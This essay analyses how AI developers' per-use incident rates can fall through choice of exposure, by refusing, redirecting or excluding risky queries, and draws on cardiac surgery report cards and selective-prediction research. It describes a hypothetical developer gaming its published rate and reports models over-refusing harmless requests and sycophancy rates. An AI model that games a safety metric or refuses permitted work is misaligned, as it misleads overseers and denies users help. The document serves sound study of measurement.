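# How AI developers could game per-use incident rates by choosing their exposure

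## How a per-use incident rate depends on what the system is used for

A per-use incident rate is the number of harmful events that a system causes or contributes to, divided by the amount of use over which they were counted. Crashes per million miles is such a rate for driverless cars, and harmful replies per million conversations would be one for a chatbot. These rates let people compare a large service with a small one, or one year with the next. A developer can lower its rate by making the system safer, but it can also do so without changing the system, by drawing more of its use from people and tasks that were already unlikely to lead to harm.

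Developers have reasons to want a low incident rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, expects insurers and liability claims to reward organisations that can show measurable safety results and to penalise those that cannot.

### From counts to rates

Most public figures on AI harm are plain counts. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue compiled mainly from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). That 55% rise is hard to interpret. Santoro writes that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using twice as much AI. He calls this the denominator problem, because the count of harms is only a numerator and means little until someone divides it by the number of opportunities for harm.

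Exposure can change the conclusion drawn from incident counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. These conversations are the exposure. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. The rate of these bad outcomes therefore fell from 60% to 33%, although the rise in their number alone would suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

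The estimate is rough. It applies OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot, and in the researchers' own uncertainty model, the probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell is only 59%. It also treats all these conversations as equivalent regardless of the user's age or the platform, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge may hide differences.

That last limitation would remain even if the counting were perfect, because a count of conversations or miles driven does not show what kind they were. Santoro treats driverless cars as the one AI field largely free of the denominator problem, since miles are easy to count. This seems too generous. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that developers testing cars in California may choose different vehicles, routes and environments, so the rate at which their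 cars drop out of self-driving mode reflects those conditions as well as the cars.

### The rate as a weighted average

To see how much the kind of use matters, an analyst can sort all of a system's uses into groups of similar risk, called strata. Ordinary queries might be one stratum and queries about self-harm another. A system's case mix, a term from hospital statistics, is the proportion of easy and hard cases it handles.

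Suppose a system has N uses in total, of which nₛ fall in stratum s, and suppose that uses in that stratum lead to incidents at a rate of rₛ. The stratum then produces nₛ × rₛ incidents. Add these up over all the strata, divide by N, and write wₛ for the share of use nₛ/N. The overall rate R is

R = Σ wₛ × rₛ

or in words, the share of use in each stratum times the incident rate in that stratum, summed over the strata. It is an average of the stratum rates, weighted by how much use each stratum gets.

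R depends only on the shares and the stratum rates. A developer can therefore lower R by reducing the stratum rates, which means making the system safer at a given kind of task, or by shifting the shares towards strata where the rates are already low. A published rate counts only recorded incidents, so a developer can also lower it by recording fewer of them, without reducing the harm. The rest of the argument assumes complete records. Shifting the shares is harder to object to than under-recording, because every figure the developer publishes can be true. Exposure selection means changing a measured rate by changing which uses it covers, whether or not the aim is to change the rate.

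How much a developer can gain from it depends on how far apart the stratum rates are. With two strata the formula rearranges to

R = r(low) + w(high) × [r(high) − r(low)]

so each percentage point of use that moves out of the high-risk stratum lowers R by one hundredth of the gap between the two rates. If the gap is zero, selection achieves nothing.

For chatbots, rates differ widely between uses. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The term covers conversations that could distort the user's picture of reality, and those in which the user was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about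 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, which considerably lowers Claude's overall rate.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the total and so contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points. If Claude had stopped taking relationship conversations, the rate over the remaining ones would have been about 6.8%. If Anthropic had instead halved the sycophancy in relationship conversations and changed nothing else, the overall rate would have fallen only to 7.5%.

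Dropping the topic would have improved the headline figure more than halving the sycophancy within it. Anthropic instead took the harder course of training its next model to be less sycophantic about relationships, which it chose because that topic produced more sycophantic conversations than any other. It reported about half as much sycophancy on the topic in the new model, in a test that began from real conversations in which earlier versions had behaved badly.

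### A worse system with a better rate

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between two developers. In the invented example below, Developer A is safer than Developer B on both kinds of query, but A handles many more of the dangerous kind. The rates are incidents per million queries.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on ordinary queries | 1 | 2 |
| Rate on high-risk queries | 100 | 150 |
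| Share of queries that are high-risk | 10% | 1% |
| Overall rate | 10.9 | 3.48 |

A's overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and B's is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 150 = 3.48. B's rate is about a third of A's, even though a customer is twice as likely to come to harm with B when asking an ordinary question and 50% more likely when asking a dangerous one.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A difference that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from work by Kügelgen and colleagues. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger proportion of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, although within every age group the proportion was larger in China. A larger share of Italy's cases were in the age groups where the disease killed more often.

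A reversal is possible only if the two systems' ranges of rates overlap. An average must lie between the lowest and highest of the numbers that go into it, so if A's rate on its worst stratum were below B's rate on its best one, no mix of queries could put B ahead. In the example the ranges do overlap, because A's rate of 100 on high-risk queries is far above B's rate of 2 on ordinary ones. Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that full reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure is not reassuring here, because a developer can influence the subgroup sizes, and the same article reports a theorem that some choice of sizes will produce a reversal whenever the ranges overlap.

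High-risk queries are 10% of A's traffic and produce 92% of its incidents. If A cut their share to 1%, its overall rate would fall from 10.9 to 1.99 with no change to the model. To reach 1.99 with the same mix of queries, A would have to reduce its rate on high-risk queries from 100 to about 11. That ninefold improvement on the hardest cases could take years, if A managed it at all, while a stricter filter might take an afternoon. Similarly, *Causal Confirmation Measures*, a paper on the statistics of such comparisons, notes that a hospital that accepts only patients who are easy to treat will have a high success rate without necessarily being a good hospital.

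### Gaming, side effects and prudent restriction

Suppose three companies start out exactly like Developer A, and each cuts its high-risk share from 10% to 1%. The first does it because an insurer is about to base its premium on the published rate. The second decided, without considering the incident rate, to sell mainly to accounting firms, whose staff seldom ask a work assistant about overdoses. The third found in internal tests that its model handles questions about self-harm badly, so it now sends those users to a crisis line until it has something better to offer them.

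The first company is gaming the rate, the second lowered it as a side effect of a business decision, and the third lowered it through a restriction that is good safety practice. All three report 1.99, because the formula doesn't include a company's motive or what happened to the people who went elsewhere. Publishing the rate for each stratum and its share of use would help a great deal, because readers could then see that the mix of uses had changed and the model had not. To learn why the mix changed, they would need information that no rate contains, such as what the company's managers wrote to each other at the time, or whether the company dropped the queries its model handled worst. One decision can also have several of these motives, since a restriction that protects users will usually lower the reported rate too.

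Side effects are probably the most common of the three, since nearly every product decision changes who uses a system and for what. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026), on how people use ChatGPT, leaves out the company's coding agent, Codex, and notes that Codex is likely drawing technical work away. OpenAI does not present this as a safety matter, and the shift may well make any incident rate it affects look worse. In the Claude data from December 2025, moving all the software conversations to a separate product would raise the rate of disempowerment potential among the rest by as much as two thirds, with the model unchanged. Rival services also differ in what they are used for, without anyone having planned it. Software development was the largest use of Claude in that sample, whereas OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes coding as a niche activity among ChatGPT's consumers. Sharma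 and colleagues expect their measure to vary between providers partly because models with different personalities attract different people.

A safer system can even end up with a higher rate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that an action that makes an outcome less likely in every subgroup must make it less likely overall, provided the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. Product changes tend to alter those sizes. If Developer B halved both its rates, to 1 and 75, and this attracted people with serious problems until they sent 10% of its queries, its overall rate would rise from 3.48 to 8.4.

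Breaking the figures down by stratum does not always explain a change in the rate, either. Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common over the period. High-risk topics took up a growing share of the sample, but the rates also rose within those topics, so a change in topics cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers could not determine what else caused the increase. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The researchers also suggest that as models get better at ordinary tasks, fewer people send feedback about plain failures, which leaves troubled conversations as a larger share of the rest. The mix of conversations within a topic such as relationships can also change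 over time.

It is also difficult to decide which shifts to excuse. If vulnerable people happen to prefer one chatbot, it is fair to allow for that when judging it. But if the chatbot's flattery draws them in and keeps them talking, the system partly causes its own high-risk share, and allowing for that share would hide some of the harm. The data tables can be identical in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the general problem: statistics alone cannot show whether a factor was already in the background or was brought about by the treatment, and the right way to divide up the data depends on which it is.

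No AI developer is publicly known to have chosen its exposure in order to improve a published rate. The best evidence of how people respond to pressure to improve such a rate comes from heart surgery, where some US states began publishing patient death rates for individual surgeons.

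## How cardiac surgery report cards changed which patients were treated

In coronary artery bypass surgery, a surgeon grafts blood vessels from elsewhere in the body so that blood can flow around blockages in the heart's arteries. Some patients have no symptoms and others have just had a heart attack, so the risk of dying varies a great deal. A surgeon's death rate is a per-use incident rate, with deaths as the incidents and operations as the exposure. Surgeons have some control over that exposure, because most bypass operations are planned ahead and a surgeon can decline a cardiologist's referral.

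New York was the first state to require hospitals to report these results publicly. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) describes how public reporting began there. On 5 December 1990, *The New York Times* printed the number of bypass operations and the risk-adjusted death rate at every hospital in the state that performed the surgery. The state had not planned to identify individual surgeons, but *Newsday* sued for the data and published surgeons' results in December 1991. From 1992, the state health department issued yearly report cards on both hospitals and surgeons, leaving out surgeons with fewer than 200 operations over three years. A hospital or surgeon with a death rate far above the state average faced a review, and the reviewers could ask them to stop operating temporarily.

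Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. The state agency calculated an expected range for each provider's death rate, based on how ill the patients were, and reported whether the actual rate fell below, within or above that range (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010, *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*). New York also adjusted its figures for patients' risk. If such adjustments were perfect, surgeons could not expect to improve their scores by turning away dangerously ill patients.

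### Why surgeons might still avoid risky patients

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why providers might select patients even when report cards adjust for risk. One is that doctors know more about their patients than the data show. The record may say that a patient has diabetes, for example, but not how severe it is. If two patients look identical in the data but the surgeon can tell that one is much frailer, refusing that patient improves the surgeon's adjusted mortality rate, because the adjustment treats both as equally risky. An AI developer could in principle exploit a similar advantage if it could read its users' conversations while an auditor saw only their topics.

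Weak surgeons have another motive to avoid sick patients. If good and bad surgeons get similar results with healthy patients and differ mainly with sick ones, a bad surgeon who operates only on healthy people is hard to tell apart from a good one, however accurate the risk adjustment. Dranove and colleagues call the evidence for this premise circumstantial. It includes a finding that sick patients will travel further and pay more to reach a good hospital, which suggests they have more to gain from one.

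Even a good surgeon may fear bad luck, because a few unexpected deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking and ruin a reputation, while a few unexpected survivals do much less good. Luck has a larger effect with sicker patients. If the risk adjustment correctly predicts a 30% risk of death for one patient and a 1% risk for another, neither will raise or lower the surgeon's score on average. But the variance of the gap between predicted and actual deaths is about 21 times as large for the first patient (0.3 × 0.7 against 0.01 × 0.99). Luck also matters more when a surgeon performs few operations. At a death rate of 3%, a surgeon with 200 operations expects six deaths, and two more from bad luck would raise the rate by a third.

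### What doctors said about their own behaviour

*Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) describes a 1995 survey of a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons. Among the surgeons, 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass, and 59% of the cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding surgeons who would take such patients.

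The cardiologists' answer is a useful check because the state was not rating them. However, 79% of the doctors named inadequate risk adjustment as an important limitation of the report cards. That belief gave many of them a reason to emphasise the harm. A surgeon who feels less willing to operate may also still do so.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York survey in which 66% of surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published death rates for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair, so the difference may reflect the effect of publication rather than risk. But a torn aorta is usually fatal without surgery, which gives surgeons a separate reason to accept the case.

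### Counting patients whom surgeons could not select

Researchers can use hospital data, but not surveys, to measure how many patients went without treatment and whether they were worse off. They have to include patients who did not have surgery, because turning risky patients away lowers the death rate among those who have it.

Dranove and colleagues therefore studied both elderly bypass patients and elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they went on to have a bypass. Surgeons have little influence over who is in the second group, because a heart attack is an emergency and patients are almost always treated at the hospital where they first arrive. Many patients in this group are candidates for surgery, and 16% of those admitted in 1994 had a bypass within a year.

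The data came from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and covered about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. The researchers used the cost and length of patients' hospital stays in the year before to estimate how ill they were. This measure is rough because about 70% of the heart attack patients had no hospital costs that year.

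To estimate the effect of the report cards, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change in other states)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed heart care nationwide, such as better drugs. The actual estimates came from regressions that also controlled for lasting differences between states and, in the analysis of individual patients, for age, sex, race and rural residence.

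The raw figures suggest that healthier patients were selected for bypass surgery in the states with report cards, New York and Pennsylvania. Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' average hospital costs in the year before surgery fell by 7.0% in those two states and rose by 0.1% in the others. For heart attack patients, the same measure rose by 8.5% in the report card states and 9.4% elsewhere. People at risk of needing surgery were therefore becoming more expensive to treat at about the same pace everywhere, while those who had surgery in the report card states were becoming healthier. In the regressions, the severity of bypass patients' illness in the report card states fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states.

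This reasoning assumes that nothing else happening at the same time changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania but not elsewhere. The researchers tested this by comparing the two states only with their neighbours Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and by allowing the report card states to have their own time trend. They still found the shift towards healthier bypass patients in both tests. The reasoning also assumes that report cards could affect how heart attack patients were treated, but not who became a heart attack patient. In support of this, the researchers found no measurable effect of report cards on the number of heart attacks among older people.

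The table shows how heart attack patients' treatment and health changed in the year after admission. "Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before admission. The estimates come in pairs because it is uncertain when New York's report cards began to affect decisions. The first estimate assumes 1991 and the second assumes 1993.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Average rate | Change among healthier patients (percentage points) | Change among sicker patients (percentage points) |
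|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | 13.1% | +0.81 or +1.39 | +0.16 or −0.13 |
| Angioplasty | 12.4% | −1.73 or −0.96 | −1.50 or −1.72 |
| Readmission with heart failure | 9.4% | −0.20 or −0.18 | +2.07 or +2.12 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | 5.5% | −0.15 or −0.11 | +0.40 or +0.41 |
| Death | 33% | +0.37 or +0.13 | +0.35 or +0.82 |

Bypass surgery became more common, but only among the healthier patients. In the comparison with neighbouring states, the share of sicker patients who had a bypass fell by about 1 percentage point. These patients also had less angioplasty, a procedure in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Both groups waited longer, with fewer patients having surgery, angioplasty or the usual preliminary diagnostic test within a day of arriving at hospital. Hospital spending in the year after the heart attack rose by about 4% on average, but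 this increase was not statistically significant in the comparison with neighbouring states.

The healthier patients gained little from their extra operations, while the sicker ones came back to hospital more often. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the increase among sicker patients was statistically significant only when the analysis used the 1993 starting date. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the report cards left patients and society worse off in the short run.

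The estimated harm to sicker patients is surprisingly large. Their use of angioplasty fell by at most 1.7 percentage points and their use of bypass surgery barely changed, yet their readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2.1 points. Even if every patient who missed an angioplasty had been readmitted with heart failure because of it, that would not explain the whole increase. The researchers think that delays and other changes in care, which their data did not capture, explain the rest. Something else may also have been going wrong for sicker patients in those two states. The test for a separate time trend would not rule this out, because it allowed for one trend across all patients but not for one among sicker patients alone.

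The researchers also analyzed bypass patients alone, as earlier studies had done, and found that their one-year death rate fell by about 1 percentage point. An analyst who looked only at surgical results would have concluded that the report cards were saving lives.

### Did patients reach better hospitals?

Report cards can also change exposure in a useful way, by guiding the sickest patients to the best hospitals. Dranove and colleagues, who used teaching status as a rough measure of hospital quality, found signs of this. The average severity of heart attack patients at teaching hospitals in the two states, measured by earlier hospital costs, rose by about 15% relative to other hospitals there. Patients within each hospital also became more alike in how ill they had been, as one would expect if patients were sorting themselves between hospitals by severity.

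Wang and colleagues object that this is an inference, since the analysis did not use the report cards' actual ratings. They examined Pennsylvania's ratings for 1998 to 2005 and found that poorly rated surgeons lost patients, but that severely ill and less severely ill patients avoided them to a similar extent. Highly rated surgeons did not gain a detectable number of patients. This does not look like better matching, although it suggests that patients or their doctors were using the ratings.

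A study of New York hospitals by Cutler and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that those with a high published death rate lost about 10% of their monthly bypass operations. Most of the patients they lost were relatively healthy. A bad rating could therefore leave a hospital with higher-risk patients on average, even if it had not changed which patients it accepted.

Whether a state reports results by hospital or by surgeon may also matter. A hospital that wants a good score has reason to assign its riskiest patients to its best surgeon, but a surgeon who is scored individually may not want them. Zhang looked for this conflict among New York patients who arrived through emergency departments after a heart attack. Hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn matched sicker patients with better surgeons after the hospital report cards came out, and the effect weakened when the surgeon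 report cards followed. Zhang found no overall effect across the state, and attributes the effect in Manhattan and Brooklyn partly to stronger competition between hospitals in the city.

### Angioplasty in states with and without reporting

Later research on angioplasty also tested whether publishing results discourages doctors from treating risky patients. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare patients with heart attacks in three states that published angioplasty results (New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania) and seven states in the region that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had the procedure, compared with 42.7% in the others. Among patients with cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, the figures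 were 41.5% and 46.7%.

States differ in many ways, so a gap between reporting and non-reporting states at one point in time is weak evidence that reporting caused it. Massachusetts is more informative because it began reporting during the study period. Before reporting began, 40.6% of its heart attack patients had angioplasty, compared with 41.8% in the non-reporting states. Afterwards, the figures were 41.1% and 45.6%. The gap widened because the rate rose in the non-reporting states and barely changed in Massachusetts, so a researcher with data from Massachusetts alone would have seen no sign of avoidance.

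*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites a survey in which almost two thirds of angioplasty specialists in New York and Massachusetts admitted that they had avoided the procedure at least twice because a bad outcome would hurt their published results. After New York excluded patients with cardiogenic shock from its public reports in 2006, those patients became 28% more likely to receive angioplasty, compared with 9% in other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016).

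It is less clear that the missing procedures would have saved lives. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall heart attack mortality between states with and without public reporting. *Public reporting reduces PCI rates in AMI patients* quotes the cardiologist Mauro Moscucci, who took this as a reason to look more closely at procedures that meet current criteria but may not help certain patients. If some of the missing angioplasties would not have helped, the doctors who avoided them did no harm, whatever their motives.

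According to NEJM Journal Watch, Waldo and colleagues compared about 58,000 heart attack patients treated from 2005 to 2011 in New York and Massachusetts, which had public reporting, with about 26,000 in six nearby states that did not. Overall, patients in the reporting states had 21% higher odds of dying in hospital than similar patients elsewhere, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015). The odds were 29% lower for patients who had angioplasty but 30% higher for those who did not.

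A published death rate for angioplasty would make these two states look safer, because it would cover only the patients who had the procedure. If doctors there had left more of the riskiest patients untreated, and treatment would not have helped those patients, the overall death rate would have been the same as in other states. The higher overall rate suggests either that leaving patients untreated did harm, or that patients in these states differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. Comparing states over a single period cannot show which explanation is right.

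### Evidence that surgery improved

Supporters of report cards can point to a large fall in deaths. Leivaditis and colleagues cite the best-known study, in which Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery dropped from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Providers in the best, middle and worst thirds all improved. This suggests that the worst third's improvement was not just a change in luck, because if it were, providers that had been lucky in the first year should have gotten worse.

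Death rates after bypass surgery were also falling nationally, so estimating New York's own contribution requires a comparison with other states. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) reports that the proportion of Medicare patients who died within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% across the country between 1987 and 1992.

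Peterson and colleagues also looked for signs that New York's surgeons were turning patients away. If they were, more residents might have had to leave the state for surgery, but the share who left fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass in New York, and the recorded risk of patients who had surgery rose.

This is good evidence that surgeons were not refusing sick patients on a large scale, but it does not rule out more limited selection. The rise in recorded risk could partly reflect more thorough record-keeping, since doctors had begun to get credit for each illness they recorded. The study also stops in 1992, when New York had only just started issuing its own report cards on surgeons. Dranove and colleagues also found more bypass surgery after heart attacks, but the increase went to healthier patients, which an overall average can hide.

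Publication could plausibly have made surgery safer without anyone turning sick patients away. Zhang retells a case from Chassin (2002) in which a New York hospital investigated its own results. Its most skilled surgeon was so busy with planned operations that most urgent and difficult cases went to two colleagues with little training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired another surgeon to take some of the planned work, moved the difficult cases to its best surgeon, and asked the other two to stop performing bypasses. Surgeons with poor results were also more likely to change profession, according to a study of 31 New York hospitals between 1989 and 2002 described in the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*.

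Studies in England found no evidence that doctors avoided risky patients. Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007), in *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*, analysed 25,730 bypass patients treated by 30 surgeons in the north-west over eight years, and saw no evidence that publication had led to fewer operations on high-risk patients. Kelham and colleagues report similar results for angioplasty in London. They followed more than 120,000 patients between 2005 and 2015, during which the UK began publishing results for individual doctors. The patients became older and more seriously ill over time, and more of them arrived in cardiogenic shock. Deaths within 30 days had been rising before publication began, and fell by 35% afterwards.

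### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which patients the researchers counted. The studies that found improvement generally followed people who had the procedure, while those that found harm followed everyone with a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues obtained both results from the same Medicare records by changing which group they followed. The London research had no comparison region and covered only patients who had angioplasty. If heart patients overall were becoming sicker, the patients treated there could have looked riskier every year even if doctors were refusing some of the sickest people. The stable treatment rate in Massachusetts shows how easily a before-and-after study could miss such avoidance.

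Counting everyone with a heart attack can hide a real improvement in surgery. About 13% of the heart attack patients in the Medicare data had a bypass. If better surgery had cut their death rate by 1 percentage point, the death rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 0.13 points. The margin of error on the estimate for deaths was several times larger.

Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths among bypass patients to selection, not to better care, but their figures are consistent with both. The death rate fell by about 1 percentage point among bypass patients with no hospital stay in the previous year, and by slightly more among those with one. The recorded shift towards healthier patients therefore cannot explain most of the improvement. Surgeons may have chosen patients who were healthier in ways that the Medicare records did not show, as the argument about doctors'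 superior knowledge predicts, or they may have become better at operating, or both.

The incentives probably also differed between countries. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in Britain's National Health Service feel less pressure from published results than American doctors, whose patients may have more choice of doctor. But they note that urgent patients can seldom choose, and that there is little evidence that patients consult the published figures. Fear of an official review or a damaged reputation may matter more than losing patients, and nobody has measured these pressures well enough to compare the two countries.

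In August 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues still described avoidance of risky patients as the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting, though they credited reporting with modest improvements in results. The long-run balance of harm and benefit is uncertain, because the Medicare study covered at most the first four years of report cards, and Dranove and colleagues warn that later gains in skill could outweigh the early harm.

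Researchers also disagree about how often turning patients away harmed them. A surgeon who declines a very sick patient may be protecting a published score, or may rightly believe the operation would be futile. In both cases the surgeon's reported death rate is likely to fall. Researchers could not use the report cards to tell these cases apart, because the cards covered only people who had the operation.

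## Refusing or redirecting hard queries and excluding risky users

A surgeon can keep a dangerous case off a report card by declining the referral. An AI developer can similarly keep risky uses out of a model's incident rate by having the model refuse a request, routing the request to another model, or barring certain people from the system. Large developers do all of these things today and give safety reasons for them, and none is known to have done them to lower a published rate.

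### Refusing requests

The study of systems that may decline to answer goes back to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking a mistake, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers now call the subject selective prediction, and they describe such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of requests that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives both as simple counts. If a model receives N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and declines the rest, then

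coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer typically scores how uncertain the model is about each answer and has it decline when the score passes a cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage, the share of queries the model answers. It also lowers selective risk, the error rate among answered queries, provided that uncertain answers are wrong more often. If the model declines every query, it makes no errors, but selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to count.

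*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured this trade-off for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The table converts two of the paper's results into counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Model answers 80% | Model answers 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 371 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 129 |
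| Questions declined | 200 | 500 |
| Selective risk | 37.5% | 25.7% |

The model's knowledge is the same in both columns. In the second, it declined 300 more questions, which avoided 171 wrong answers but also lost 129 right ones. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for pub trivia, yet selective risk falls by the same amount in either case.

An error rate published without its coverage can be almost meaningless. In the same research, Qwen-7B answered science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, and two methods of scoring its confidence could each bring its error rate down to 10%. With the first, which used the average likelihood the model gave to its answer, it could answer less than 1% of the questions. With the second, which had the model check its own answer, it could answer 46%.

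The incident rate also depends on whether refused requests stay in the denominator. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model can lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. This works if the rate is errors per question asked, because each refusal counts as a question without an error. Random refusals don't change the error rate among answered questions, but a model can lower that rate by refusing the questions it would get wrong. The paper therefore compares models' risk at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

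The same thing happens with incidents. Developer A, from the earlier example, causes 1 incident per million ordinary queries and 100 per million high-risk queries, which make up a tenth of its traffic. Suppose it tries some filters.

| What the filter refuses | Share of all queries refused | Incidents per million answered | Incidents per million received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
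| 9% of queries, at random | 9% | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 90% of high-risk queries | 9% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 90% of high-risk and 5% of ordinary queries | 13.5% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The last filter is worse than the one above it, since a third of the queries it refuses are ordinary ones. Yet neither rate differs between the two filters at this level of precision. A developer that watched only its incident rate would have no reason to fix the false alarms.

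It would also have no obvious place to stop. Refusing a group of queries lowers the rate per answered query whenever that group is riskier than average. The average then falls, so a group that used to be safer than average can become riskier than average, and refusing it lowers the rate again. A developer that kept doing this would end up serving only its safest customers, though in practice it would lose too much business long before then.

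### Refusals of harmless requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the protein involved. One concerned a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from an organism under tight legal controls. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, and three models refused more than half of the harmless versions.

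Models that refused more often were not reliably better at refusing the right requests. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the most dangerous versions from the harmless ones, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7's gap between refusal rates on the most dangerous and the harmless versions was 65% smaller than its predecessors', and it was no better at refusing the dangerous ones. On those figures, it must have been refusing more harmless requests, which would not have raised its incident rate for biology.

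A low refusal rate can also reflect poor judgment. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, because they asked for practical help making something more harmful and had no defensive or medical purpose. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only 1 of 75 attempts.

Unnecessary refusals also cluster by topic. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested older open models on harmless tasks after telling them to adopt the persona of someone from a particular social group. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive, and 0.15% of the time on a logical inference task. A model that refuses more often on sensitive subjects shifts the mix of queries it answers towards safer ones.

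The largest gaps appear in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, responded to 1.5% of test requests for advanced security work, such as chaining together several software flaws to break into a system. A version for vetted professionals responded to 95%. OpenAI says it restricts the general model because the same answers would help criminals. But many defenders complain about refusals, and their systems stay exposed while they wait for an answer. Any incident rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on advanced security work would reflect only the roughly 1.5% of requests it answered.

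A model can become safer while refusing less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, the improvement came from the model rather than from a narrower set of queries, but readers would need the refusal rates for each kind of request to check this.

### Passing requests to another model

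Refusing a request removes it from the developer's service, whereas redirecting it moves it to another of the developer's models. Suppose a developer's main model handles 9 million ordinary queries and 1 million high-risk ones a month, while a backup model handles 5 million ordinary queries. Both cause 1 incident per million ordinary queries, and the main model causes 100 per million high-risk ones. The developer then routes every high-risk query to the backup. The table gives incidents per million queries.

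| | Main model | Backup model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routing | 10.9 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| After, if the backup is equally safe on high-risk queries | 1.0 | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| After, if the backup causes half as many incidents on them | 1.0 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| After, if the backup causes 50% more incidents on them | 1.0 | 25.8 | 10.9 |

The main model's rate falls by the same amount whether the routing helped people, hurt them or made no difference. The backup model's rate looks much worse even where the backup halved the harm. Only the combined rate for both models shows whether the routing helped or hurt users.

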